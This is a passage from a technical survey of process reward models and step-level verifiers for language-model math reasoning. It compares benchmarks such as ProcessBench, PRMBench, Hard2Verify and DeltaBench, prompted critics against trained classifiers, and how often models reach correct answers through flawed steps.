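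Inserting errors lets researchers control what they test. Every class except the multi-solution one has about 750 cases, a balance that would be hard to get from mistakes models make on their own. But the rewritten solutions can be unlike anything a model would write while trying to solve a problem.

One published case shows this. The task is to compute (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8), and the solution correctly reduces it to a product of squared sines. At step 8, the rewritten version switches to the formula for a sum of sines, which doesn't help with a product. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but step 9 is just a correct statement of the sum formula, and step 15 gives the right answer, 1/8. A PRM that accepts either step loses credit. The final step, which is labeled correct, includes the comment "the mistake didn't change the value of x", which makes sense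 only if the writer planted the mistake.

Five volunteers checked 10% of the 6,216 cases and approved more than 92% of the modifications. If that rate holds for the rest, as many as 500 cases could have a faulty modification.

PRMs still rank in a similar order on inserted and natural errors. Six of the PRMs in the earlier ProcessBench table also have a PRMScore, and all but the Math-Shepherd PRM are in the same order on both benchmarks. The gaps between them are very different, though. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B leads Skywork-PRM-7B by 31 points on ProcessBench but by only 0.4 on PRMBench (65.5 against 65.1). Skywork's PRMBench score is doubtful, because Song and colleagues report it as 36.2 in another comparison, perhaps with a different threshold. PRMBench is more useful for finding which errors a PRM misses than for judging how far one PRM is ahead of another.

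### Olympiad proofs by stronger models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses only natural errors, but its problems are much harder. The 80 problems come from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and divided them into steps. Filtering left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, mostly requests for a proof, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench.

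The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours on the labels. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. Annotators had to reject any step that relied on an earlier error, even if its own algebra was sound, and any step that used a theorem without meeting its conditions. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. The annotators marked this as an error, but an open language model acting as verifier accepted it.

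The first error in a proof can also be hard to locate, because an omission doesn't occur at a particular step. If a proof leaves out a whole case, every written step may still be true. Annotators were instructed to mark the last step as wrong in such cases, so the labeled position is a convention.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify uses the same formula as ProcessBench, which Pandit and colleagues call "balanced F1", so the metric does not explain the 41-point difference. The PRM scores 71.1 on ProcessBench's Omni-MATH subset alone, so the easier subsets account for about 7 of the 41 points.

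| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Omni-MATH subset of ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| First error located, flawed solutions | 64.8% | 28.0% |
| Clean solutions passed | 78.8% | 55.6% |
| F1 | 71.1 | 37.3 |

The PRM percentages for Hard2Verify are consistent with a test on 18 error-free and 82 flawed solutions, presumably the half of the benchmark that the researchers did not use to tune thresholds. With so few cases, the F1 has a margin of error of roughly ±10 points. The threshold was also a compromise among three tasks, and one tuned only to locate the first error might have done somewhat better. Neither effect is large enough to explain a 34-point fall.

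The problems are also harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, most tasks have no checkable answer, and the annotators required justification for every claim. Pandit and colleagues do not report separate results for open-ended and short-answer problems, so it is unclear how much each of these differences contributed to the drop. The lack of checkable answers probably doesn't explain it alone. By their count, about 350 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH cases in ProcessBench are already open-ended, and the PRM still scores 71.1 on the Omni-MATH set. PRMs mostly learn from problems with short answers, but the drop is not limited to them. Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model, fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

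Most of the PRM's mistakes are in locating the error. It flagged some step in 78% of the flawed solutions but the right step in only 28%, so it flagged the wrong step in half of them.

The F1 of 37.3 is poor but well above chance, since the guesser described earlier could reach about 12 with about nine steps per solution. Pandit and colleagues say the PRMs perform significantly below random guessing, but they define random guessing as 50% accuracy on both clean and flawed solutions, and a blind guesser would not find the exact faulty step in half of the flawed ones.

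The same PRM accepted 78% of the steps labeled wrong when the task was to judge every step. This figure depends heavily on the labeling rule. Many of those steps may be valid deductions from an earlier false result, and a PRM that judges steps one at a time would accept them.

### Traces that correct themselves

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long traces in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes go back. A trace for the fraction problem might run like this:

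| Index | Line |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7). |
| 1 | So 5x = 6x − 7, which gives x = 7. |
| 2 | Check: 7/14 is 1/2, not 2/5, so the bracket must be wrong. |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. |

Under the ProcessBench rule, the first error is at index 1, just as it would be if the trace had stopped there with the wrong answer. The index is accurate, but the solution does not fail at that step. Discarding every solution that contains an error would therefore lose a correct and well-checked answer.

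*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaging 4,418 tokens each. The problems cover mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and general reasoning. The researchers split each trace at blank lines, then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections that each cover one subtask. The average trace has 16 sections.

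Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees recorded whether each section contained an error and, if so, where in the section it first occurred. They also recorded whether the section was useful, whether it introduced a new strategy and whether it reconsidered earlier work. A trace can therefore have several "first errors", one for each faulty section, and verifiers have to find all the faulty sections. On average, 27% of sections were redundant and about 68% of attempts at reflection were useless.

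GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2. He et al. doubted that thresholds from other benchmarks would suit long traces, so they flagged every section that the PRM scored more than one standard deviation below the dataset mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, this rule flags about 16% of sections, regardless of how many contain errors. The PRM's low F1 may be partly due to this rule.

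DeltaBench probably contains few traces in which the model makes an error and then successfully corrects it. Before annotation, the researchers used automated checks to select traces that were likely to contain errors, largely by testing whether the result was correct. These checks would often have excluded traces that recovered from an error. How well PRMs distinguish corrected errors from those that make the result wrong remains largely untested.

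*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) presents a PRM for long traces that scores both the individual steps and the trace as a whole. The paper reports improvements in training-data selection, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, but these do not directly show that the PRM locates errors. On Hard2Verify, its 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 28.7 for locating the first error, below the 32.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. However, Hard2Verify's solutions are finished proofs, and the developers built the PRM for exploratory traces.

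### Science, code and tool use

Song and colleagues also made a science version of PRMBench, with about 5,500 cases in physics, chemistry and biology. They found that PRMs do worse on it than on the mathematical version, with average scores of 55.4 in biology and 55.2 in chemistry, compared with 57.7 in mathematics. But the biology and mathematics scores are not directly comparable, because about 37% of the biology steps are wrong, compared with 16% in mathematics. A verifier that accepts every step would score about 39 in biology and 46 in mathematics.

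Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained on mathematics, scored highest among the PRMs in both biology (73.7) and chemistry (71.4). Its ability to spot false steps evidently carries over to science questions, at least when a language model has inserted the errors.

There is less evidence for code. On DeltaBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an F1 of 23.8 on programming, compared with an already low 29.6 on mathematics. MR-Ben, an earlier benchmark of 5,975 human-labeled cases in the sciences, logic and code, was more a test of general language models than of PRMs.

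The newest benchmarks are for agents that use tools. Each step is an action, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent runs on tasks such as web research and customer service. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 choices between two actions, made from agent runs. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses CUAStepBench, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer.

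| Benchmark | What counts as a step | Label | Who labeled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | One message from the agent, with any tool call | +1, 0 or −1 | Two people per run |
| ToolPRMBench | One choice between a correct and an incorrect action | The better action | Language models, with some human checks |
| CUAStepBench | One step in operating a computer | Right or wrong | People |

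In AgentProcessBench, a step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The 0 label is for exploration, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. CUAStepBench has no such label, so every exploratory click has to count as right or wrong.

Fan and colleagues also have an explicit rule for repairs. After an error, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. The correction gets +1. This rule would mark only line 1 of the trace above as wrong and would credit the check that caught the error.

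The two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps. They had seen labels proposed by three language models, which may have made their answers more alike. When a separate group relabeled 100 runs without those suggestions, 84.1% of their labels matched the originals. The suggestions may therefore have influenced the labels, but not enough to undermine the benchmark.

All 20 verifiers in the study were prompted language models. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly and correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in 65.8% of runs. The second figure is plain accuracy, so a verifier that never flags an error can still score above zero, which it can't on ProcessBench F1. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, because the value of a search may become clear only when the agent uses the results.

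Unlike Fan and colleagues, Li and colleagues tested PRMs trained on mathematics. They grouped Math-Shepherd and two other mathematical models with a PRM for web navigation. Many of these PRMs and the open language models struggled to exceed 55% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that skill learned from mathematics, which carried over to biology and chemistry questions, hardly carries over to tool calls.

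PRMs that Li and colleagues trained on tool use did much better, though perhaps partly because they learned to recognize where each action came from. The correct action in each pair comes from a reference solution or from the language model that annotated the run, while the incorrect one comes from the agent. Two of the three specialized PRMs lost 20.4% and 13.6% of their accuracy on tasks unlike their training data, and Li and colleagues suspect that these models had relied on patterns specific to that data. The third, trained by reinforcement learning, also improved on unfamiliar tasks.

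## Prompted language models against trained step classifiers

Most of the PRMs discussed so far are classifiers that read a solution and output only a score for each step. A prompted critic instead writes out its check of the steps. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, general language models used this way scored higher than the best PRMs. On ProcessBench, the leading approach has changed more than once since December 2024, and the result depends heavily on how much text the critic writes.

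Zheng and colleagues, for example, built a PRM by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with one that classifies steps as correct or wrong, then training the model on PRM800K. The new layer classifies each step at the blank line that ends it. Its output there depends only on the text up to that point, so the model can score every step in a single pass over the solution.

The critics are general models given a prompt and no extra training. The prompt contains the problem, the solution split into numbered paragraphs, and an instruction to return the index of the earliest paragraph with an error. One critic was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. On the cosine problem from ProcessBench, it checks the solution in order and finds no error in paragraphs 0 and 1. At paragraph 2, it checks the claim that cos θ =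 cos(180° − θ) by listing several related identities and then trying θ = 30°. Since cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, the claim is false. The critic returns 2, the correct index, without working out the answer to the problem, 152.

### How the lead changed hands

The table gives average ProcessBench F1 for some of the main models. In the third column, a critic with eight checks ran eight times on each solution, and the index it gave most often counted as its answer.

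| Verifier | Type | Checks per solution | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (2024) | Classifier | 1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (2024) | Critic | 8 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Critic | 1 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (2024) | Critic | 8 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (2024) | Critic | 1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | Classifier | 1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | Classifier | 1 | 78.3 |
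| QwQ-32B (2025) | Critic | 1 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | Critic | 1 | 75.5 |

In December 2024, the stronger prompted critics beat every PRM in the study, but small critics did very badly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 as a critic, while the PRM800K classifier built on the same model scored 56.5. At that size, training on human step labels helped far more than the ability to write out a check.

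The PRMs released in January 2025 scored higher than all the open critics of the time, but not higher than o1-mini. The next open reasoning models nearly caught up with these PRMs. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 45.0 on the same test. Neither model was trained as a checker, so most of the 30-point difference probably comes from the first model's habit of reasoning at length.

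These critics are no longer close to the best available. Kim and colleagues did not test o1, Gemini 2.5 or Claude because of the cost, so their figures are weak evidence of how well the strongest critics would do. The comparison may also differ on harder material, since the score of Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell further on Hard2Verify than that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

### Checking one step at a time

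Kim and colleagues prompted the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differently and got an average of 82.8, which is 4.5 points above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. They call the model once for each step, giving it the problem and the solution up to and including that step. They instruct it to output 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not, without solving the problem or considering whether the step is useful. The first step that gets a 0 is the predicted error.

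A ProcessBench solution has 7.56 steps on average, so this takes about as many calls as running an ordinary critic eight times, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. The last column combines them by taking eight votes on every step.

| Critic | One check | Eight votes on the whole solution | One check per step | Eight votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
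| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Checking each step separately beat repeated votes for all four models, though by less than a point for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Kim and colleagues suggest that a critic examines a step more thoroughly when it has only that step to judge. Ordinary chat models also gain, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score rising from 45.0 to 60.0.

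The DeepSeek model's 4.5-point lead over the 72-billion-parameter PRM depends on using both methods together. With one check per step, the lead is only 0.3 points, which is too small to show which model is better. The full lead takes about 60 calls per solution, and the resulting score is still 5 points below what o1-mini scored with a single call in 2024.

### Training a model to write checks

Generative PRMs write out a check like a critic but learn from step labels like a classifier. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, first examined how untrained reasoning models fail as critics on the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH subsets. Many checks ended without a usable verdict. Sometimes the model solved the problem from scratch instead of judging the solution, and sometimes it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model's checks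 usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens when its answer was right, while the lengths for wrong answers were spread more evenly, with a sharp peak at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. Changing a few words of the prompt could move F1 by 3 or 4 points.

The researchers built ThinkPRM to fix this with very little data. They had QwQ-32B-Preview generate written checks of solutions from PRM800K, and kept a check only if it was reasonably short, had the right format and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels. Training the largest model on these took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

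A classifier built from the same base model as ThinkPRM was trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench with about 1% of the labels. But ThinkPRM was also trained on the text of the checks, which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote, while the classifier was trained only on verdicts.

Training taught ThinkPRM, among other things, to finish its checks. Afterward, the checks were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, and most of the models produced far fewer invalid verdicts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points. A thousand training examples could hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so it probably already had much of the ability but was failing to give a verdict.

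The quality of the labels still matters. Khalifa and colleagues also tried keeping every check whose verdict on the last step matched whether the final answer was right, ignoring the earlier steps. This gave them 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 when they filtered by step labels, but the resulting PRM was clearly worse at guiding a search.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, used no human step labels at all. They started from Monte Carlo estimates of $V_t$, but replaced the usual hard label with one that compares the chance of success after a step with the chance before it:

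$$P_t = \frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}, \qquad y_t = \mathbb{1}[P_t \ge 0.8]$$

A step that cuts the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4 has a ratio of 0.5 and gets a 0, although a hard label would be 1. On a difficult problem, a step that lowers the chance from 0.10 to 0.09 has a ratio of 0.9 and gets a 1.

QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis of each step and a short program to test it. In the fraction problem, for instance, the program could expand 2(3x − 7) and print 6x − 14, which contradicts the 6x − 7 in the step. The researchers ran the program, added its output to the text and let the model finish its verdict. They kept a solution only if the model's verdicts agreed with the Monte Carlo labels on every step, which removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples, all from MATH problems. Even this small set took a lot of computing, since each step needed between 32 and 128 completions.

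Zhao and colleagues also trained a version on the same data that outputs only "yes" or "no", without the analysis and code. At 7 billion parameters it scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, while GenPRM scored 75.2 in one pass and 80.5 when they averaged eight passes. The new labeling rule explains little of this gap, because GenPRM still scored 73.2 with ordinary hard labels. Running the programs also explains little of it. Averaged over eight passes, the full system scored 79.3 with the programs switched off, and a GenPRM trained only on the written analysis scored 78.8. Running the programs helped more when the model was trained only on code, raising its score from 64.2 to 69.6.

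GenPRM is trained from the same DeepSeek models that Kim and colleagues prompt as critics, so comparing the scores gives a rough idea of how much the training adds to step-by-step prompting.

| Base model | Prompted per step, one check | GenPRM, one pass | Prompted per step, eight votes | GenPRM, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.8 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.6 | 77.6 | 82.8 | 82.6 |

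Training raises the smaller model's score by 7 to 10 points but doesn't improve the larger model's. The two studies used different prompts and settings, but a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model apparently checks these solutions about as well without the training as with it.

### More checking for the same verifier

A trained step classifier gives the same scores every time, so running it again adds nothing. A model that writes out its checks can run several times in parallel or continue a single check for longer. With eight passes, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM gained 2.3 points on GSM8K and 7.0 on Omni-MATH, so repetition helped more on the harder problems.

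Khalifa and colleagues lengthened a single check by adding a phrase such as "Let's verify again" and letting the model continue. On 200 Omni-MATH cases from ProcessBench, ThinkPRM used the extra tokens better than the untrained critic, whose F1 fell once the check passed about 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM beat the critic by 7.2 F1 points at equal token budgets, and it beat the classifier by 15. With only 200 cases, each F1 has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so the lead over the classifier is the more reliable of the two. In a test on choosing answers, longer checks and parallel checks did about equally well, though parallel checks did slightly better in some cases.

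ThinkPRM checks steps in sequence, and Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once it marks a step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong too. This hardly matters for finding the first error, where only the first flag counts, but it would distort scores on a benchmark that labels every step. Prompting separately for each step should avoid the problem, because each prompt contains the earlier steps but not the earlier verdicts.

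### Whether the comparison is fair

Zheng and colleagues scored their open critics by a vote over eight runs, but ran the PRMs only once. They also published the critics' results for a single run, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. In that setting, QwQ-32B-Preview averages 49.1 instead of 71.5, below the PRM trained on PRM800K. Kim and colleagues got a similar 50.9 from single checks. Voting matters much less for other models, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct drops only from 61.2 to 58.5 without it. GPT-4o and o1-mini each had one run, so voting does not explain their leads over the PRMs of 2024.

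Comparing the number of votes greatly understates the difference in computation. Kim and colleagues estimate the computation for a call as the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The next table applies this estimate to an invented 500-token solution. It assumes 3,000 tokens for a ThinkPRM check, which is within the range that Khalifa and colleagues report, and 1,000 tokens for each single-step check.

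| Verifier | Tokens | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7B classifier reading the solution | 500 | 1 |
| 72B classifier reading the solution | 500 | 10 |
| ThinkPRM-14B writing one check | 3,000 | 12 |
| 32B critic, eight votes on each of 7.5 steps | 60,000 | 550 |

On these assumptions, ThinkPRM uses about as much computation as a large classifier, while the critic that beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B by 4.5 points used roughly 50 times as much. The estimate is too low for the critic because it leaves out the tokens the critic reads in each call. Written checks are also slower than these figures suggest, because a model reads a whole solution at once but writes one token at a time. Kim and colleagues found that eight solutions with careful checking could match 64 with a classifier for similar total computation, but that result compares ways of reaching right answers, not the skill of the checkers.

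A critic can use its tokens to solve the problem itself and compare the results, which is a different skill from judging whether a step follows from the ones before it. Khalifa and colleagues saw models do this. Kim and colleagues forbid it in their prompt, but nothing ensures that a model follows the instruction.

Being able to solve the problems would not be enough to earn a high score on ProcessBench, because a critic also has to identify the step where the error occurs. Suppose a critic always knows the right answer to an Omni-MATH problem, accepts every solution that reaches it, and guesses the position of the error in all the others. It would accept every error-free solution. But 259 of the 759 flawed solutions have right final answers, so it would accept those too, and it would guess the right step in only about one in nine of the remaining 500. Its F1 would be about 14. A critic that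 compares intermediate results with its own could do much better, at least on problems it can solve.

This is harder with the step-by-step prompt, because the critic does not see the final answer until the last step. A model that is good at mathematics is also not necessarily good at checking it. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model, averages 45.5 as a critic, while the general model of the same size averages 61.2. Even so, a critic that relies on its own solutions would be least reliable on problems it cannot solve, and ProcessBench does not separate those problems from the rest.

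### Missed errors and false alarms

The F1 hides how differently the verifiers fail. These are their accuracies on the Omni-MATH subset, with eight votes for the open critics.

| Verifier | First error located | Clean solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, critic | 32.0% | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, critic | 0.9% | 98.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, critic | 36.6% | 90.9% | 52.2 |
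| GPT-4o, critic | 45.2% | 65.6% | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, critic | 55.7% | 68.0% | 61.3 |
| o1-mini, critic | 74.8% | 91.7% | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, classifier | 29.8% | 86.3% | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, classifier | 64.8% | 78.8% | 71.1 |

Critics vary in the mistakes they make. One small model flags almost every error-free solution, and another almost never locates an error. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o have nearly the same F1, but Qwen mostly misses errors, while GPT-4o wrongly flags a third of the error-free solutions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains of one PRM, GenPRM, mainly to finding more of the wrong steps.

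Step-by-step critics look much too strict when judged only by final answers. In a test of that kind, the 32-billion-parameter critic of Kim and colleagues rejected about a third of the solutions with right answers and accepted about a tenth of those with wrong ones. To investigate such rejections, the researchers read 90 solutions with right final answers in which the 7-billion-parameter critic had flagged a step. In 40 of them the first flagged step was wrong, and in 8 of those 40 the solution later corrected the mistake. For example, one solution to a problem about how many pencils can be left over after an equal division among three bags first gives the number as one, then three steps later corrects it to two.

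The other 50 were genuine false alarms. In 21 the critic rejected sound reasoning, and in 17 it rejected a plan or a restatement of the problem, which contained nothing that could be wrong. The remaining 12 arose because a language model had split the solution into steps badly, for instance by putting two equations together on one line. So the critic was right in nearly half of the apparent false alarms, and better step boundaries could remove some of the rest.

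### When a classifier is the better choice

Search requires many judgments. The DeepMind procedure described earlier scores 96 candidates at each of up to 15 steps, or up to 1,440 judgments per problem. At 500 tokens per judgment, a critic would write up to 720,000 tokens for each problem. Khalifa and colleagues used a small policy model in their search tests because search is slow, and their verifier in those tests had only 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning also requires many judgments, since it uses scores for every solution the policy model writes during training.

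Classifiers are also competitive on easy problems. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 87.3 in one pass, while the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek critic scores 86.6 after about 40 calls. On the harder Omni-MATH, the critic scores 9 points higher. Similarly, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scores lower than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on GSM8K even with eight passes, but higher on Omni-MATH with one.

A classifier may also be easier to use for ranking solutions. Khalifa and colleagues note that the "yes" probabilities that generative PRMs use as scores cluster near 0 and 1. Many solutions can therefore get almost the same score, unless the user runs several checks on each and averages the scores.

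Written checks are more attractive when there are few solutions to judge, the problems are hard or the subject is unfamiliar. Khalifa and colleagues used verifier scores to choose among 32 answers to each of 86 graduate-level physics questions. ThinkPRM beat the classifier trained on all of PRM800K by 8 points, which is only about seven questions. On a coding benchmark, it led by 4.5 points. Neither verifier was trained on step labels from outside mathematics.

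A verifier could also save tokens by writing out a check only for the steps that need one, though this is useful only if it can identify those steps. Dyve-14B, a PRM that chooses between fast and slow verification for each step, averages 55.8 in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on PRM800K.

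## Correct answers reached through wrong steps

A solution can contain a wrong step and still end with the right answer. Such solutions are a hard test for a PRM because the final answer doesn't reveal the error. Several papers call them "false positives", since a program that compares only final answers accepts them.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example of a correct answer reached through wrong steps, written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with rewards for correct final answers. In the problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started.

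Undoing a round means undoing all three moves. The model undid one move at a time and counted each as a whole round.

| Move undone | Result | What the model took it for |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in the y-axis | (7, −1) | Position after round 5 |
| Shift up by 2 | (7, −3) | Position after round 4 |
| Reflection in the x-axis | (7, 3) | Position after round 3 |
| Reflection in the y-axis | (−7, 3) | Position after round 2 |
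| Shift up by 2 | (−7, 1) | Position after round 1 |
| Reflection in the x-axis | (−7, −1) | Starting point |

The first line is wrong because the point is at (7, 3) after five rounds. The model undid two rounds instead of six. It got the right answer only because any two rounds return a point to its original position, which the solution never mentions. If the problem had specified five rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

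### How a wrong solution gets the right answer

Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws in this model's right-answer solutions into six types. The examples are theirs, shortened.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed pattern | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it true for all n | 21 |
| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |
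| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be so | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| "Miracle step" | Writes the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |

Two errors can also cancel, as when a solution drops a minus sign twice. Mang and colleagues count this as a harmless error.

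Of the 131 flaws, 73 are guessed patterns, unchecked conditions or unproved assumptions. In these cases, every statement may be true, but the argument for it is missing. A PRM that checks only whether each statement is true would then find no error.

A wrong solution is more likely to reach the correct answer by chance when there are few possible answers. A blind guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Some contests reduce the number of possible answers by asking for m + n when the real answer is a fraction m/n. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that found a probability of 9/20 when the correct value was 7/22, but its final answer was still correct because both fractions give 29.

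Chance is a weaker explanation for a correct answer when many answers are possible. To test whether the model already had access to the answers, the researchers made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the model's 64 for 83% of problems where the solution had a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where it had other flaws. This fits the idea that the model has memorized some answers from its training data and jumps to them when its derivation fails, though Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

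### How common these solutions are

Uesato and colleagues had measured wrong steps behind right answers on grade-school problems in 2022. ProcessBench shows how the rate grows with difficulty.

| Subset | Solutions with right answers | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

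Some increase would occur even if accidents were equally common everywhere. If a model solves a problem soundly with probability $s$ and reaches the answer through a flawed solution with probability $f$, the flawed share of its right answers is

$$\frac{f}{s + f}$$

With $f$ fixed at 3%, the share is about 3% when $s$ is 90%, and 23% when $s$ is 10%.

The ProcessBench rates don't measure how often today's models reach correct answers through wrong steps. The solutions come from twelve open models released by 2024, and Zheng and colleagues sampled them so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models would dominate. They also fixed the numbers of right and wrong answers in advance, so the counts don't show what share of all a model's solutions have correct answers but flawed steps. Counting missing justification as an error raised the rates, while discarding disputed solutions probably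 lowered them.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 256 solutions per problem, used a reward model to choose among them or guide a search, and had people read the resulting solutions. Accuracy generally rose with more samples, but it remained lower when judged by a full reading than by the final answer alone. Flawed reasoning was again more common among correct answers to harder problems. On AIME, the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a higher share of these flawed solutions than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, largely because it skipped more of the reasoning. One of its solutions describes seven steps in general terms and then gives the answer without calculating anything. The annotators were allowed to ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, so their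 standard was looser than that of ProcessBench.

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad contestants and finalists of national selections graded full solutions to contest problems with known answers. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) also used human checks, on olympiad problems. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to look for flaws.

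| Study | Model and problems | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Right Is Not Enough* | 117 right answers to olympiad problems | 50% |
| Ding and colleagues | Three open models, training problems | 20–40% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | o3, recent contests | Almost 30% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, recent contests | 8% |
| Mang and colleagues | o4-mini, selected problems | 12 of 25 |
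| Mang and colleagues | GPT-5, selected problems | 4 of 29 |

The last two rows overstate the usual rate because they cover only problems on which the small Qwen model's correct answers all came from flawed solutions. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are better estimates of how often strong models reached correct answers through wrong steps in mid-2025, at least when asked for a full solution. Two graders of the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which Dekoninck and colleagues take to mean that each grader errs about 5% of the time. Grading error could therefore explain some of Gemini's 8%, but not most of o3's share. None of these studies covers a model released in 2026.

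### Whether PRMs detect them

When a solution's final answer is wrong, a verifier can flag a likely error without following the steps, either by solving the problem itself or by checking whether the answer looks odd. When the final answer is right, the same shortcuts lead it to accept the solution even if a step is wrong. A verifier that judged only the final answer, and always judged it correctly, would miss all 521 solutions in ProcessBench that reach a correct answer through wrong steps.

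Zhang and colleagues measured how often PRMs detect the wrong step in these 521 cases. The table gives some of their results in percent. The "All 521" column, calculated from their figures, treats all the cases as one set.

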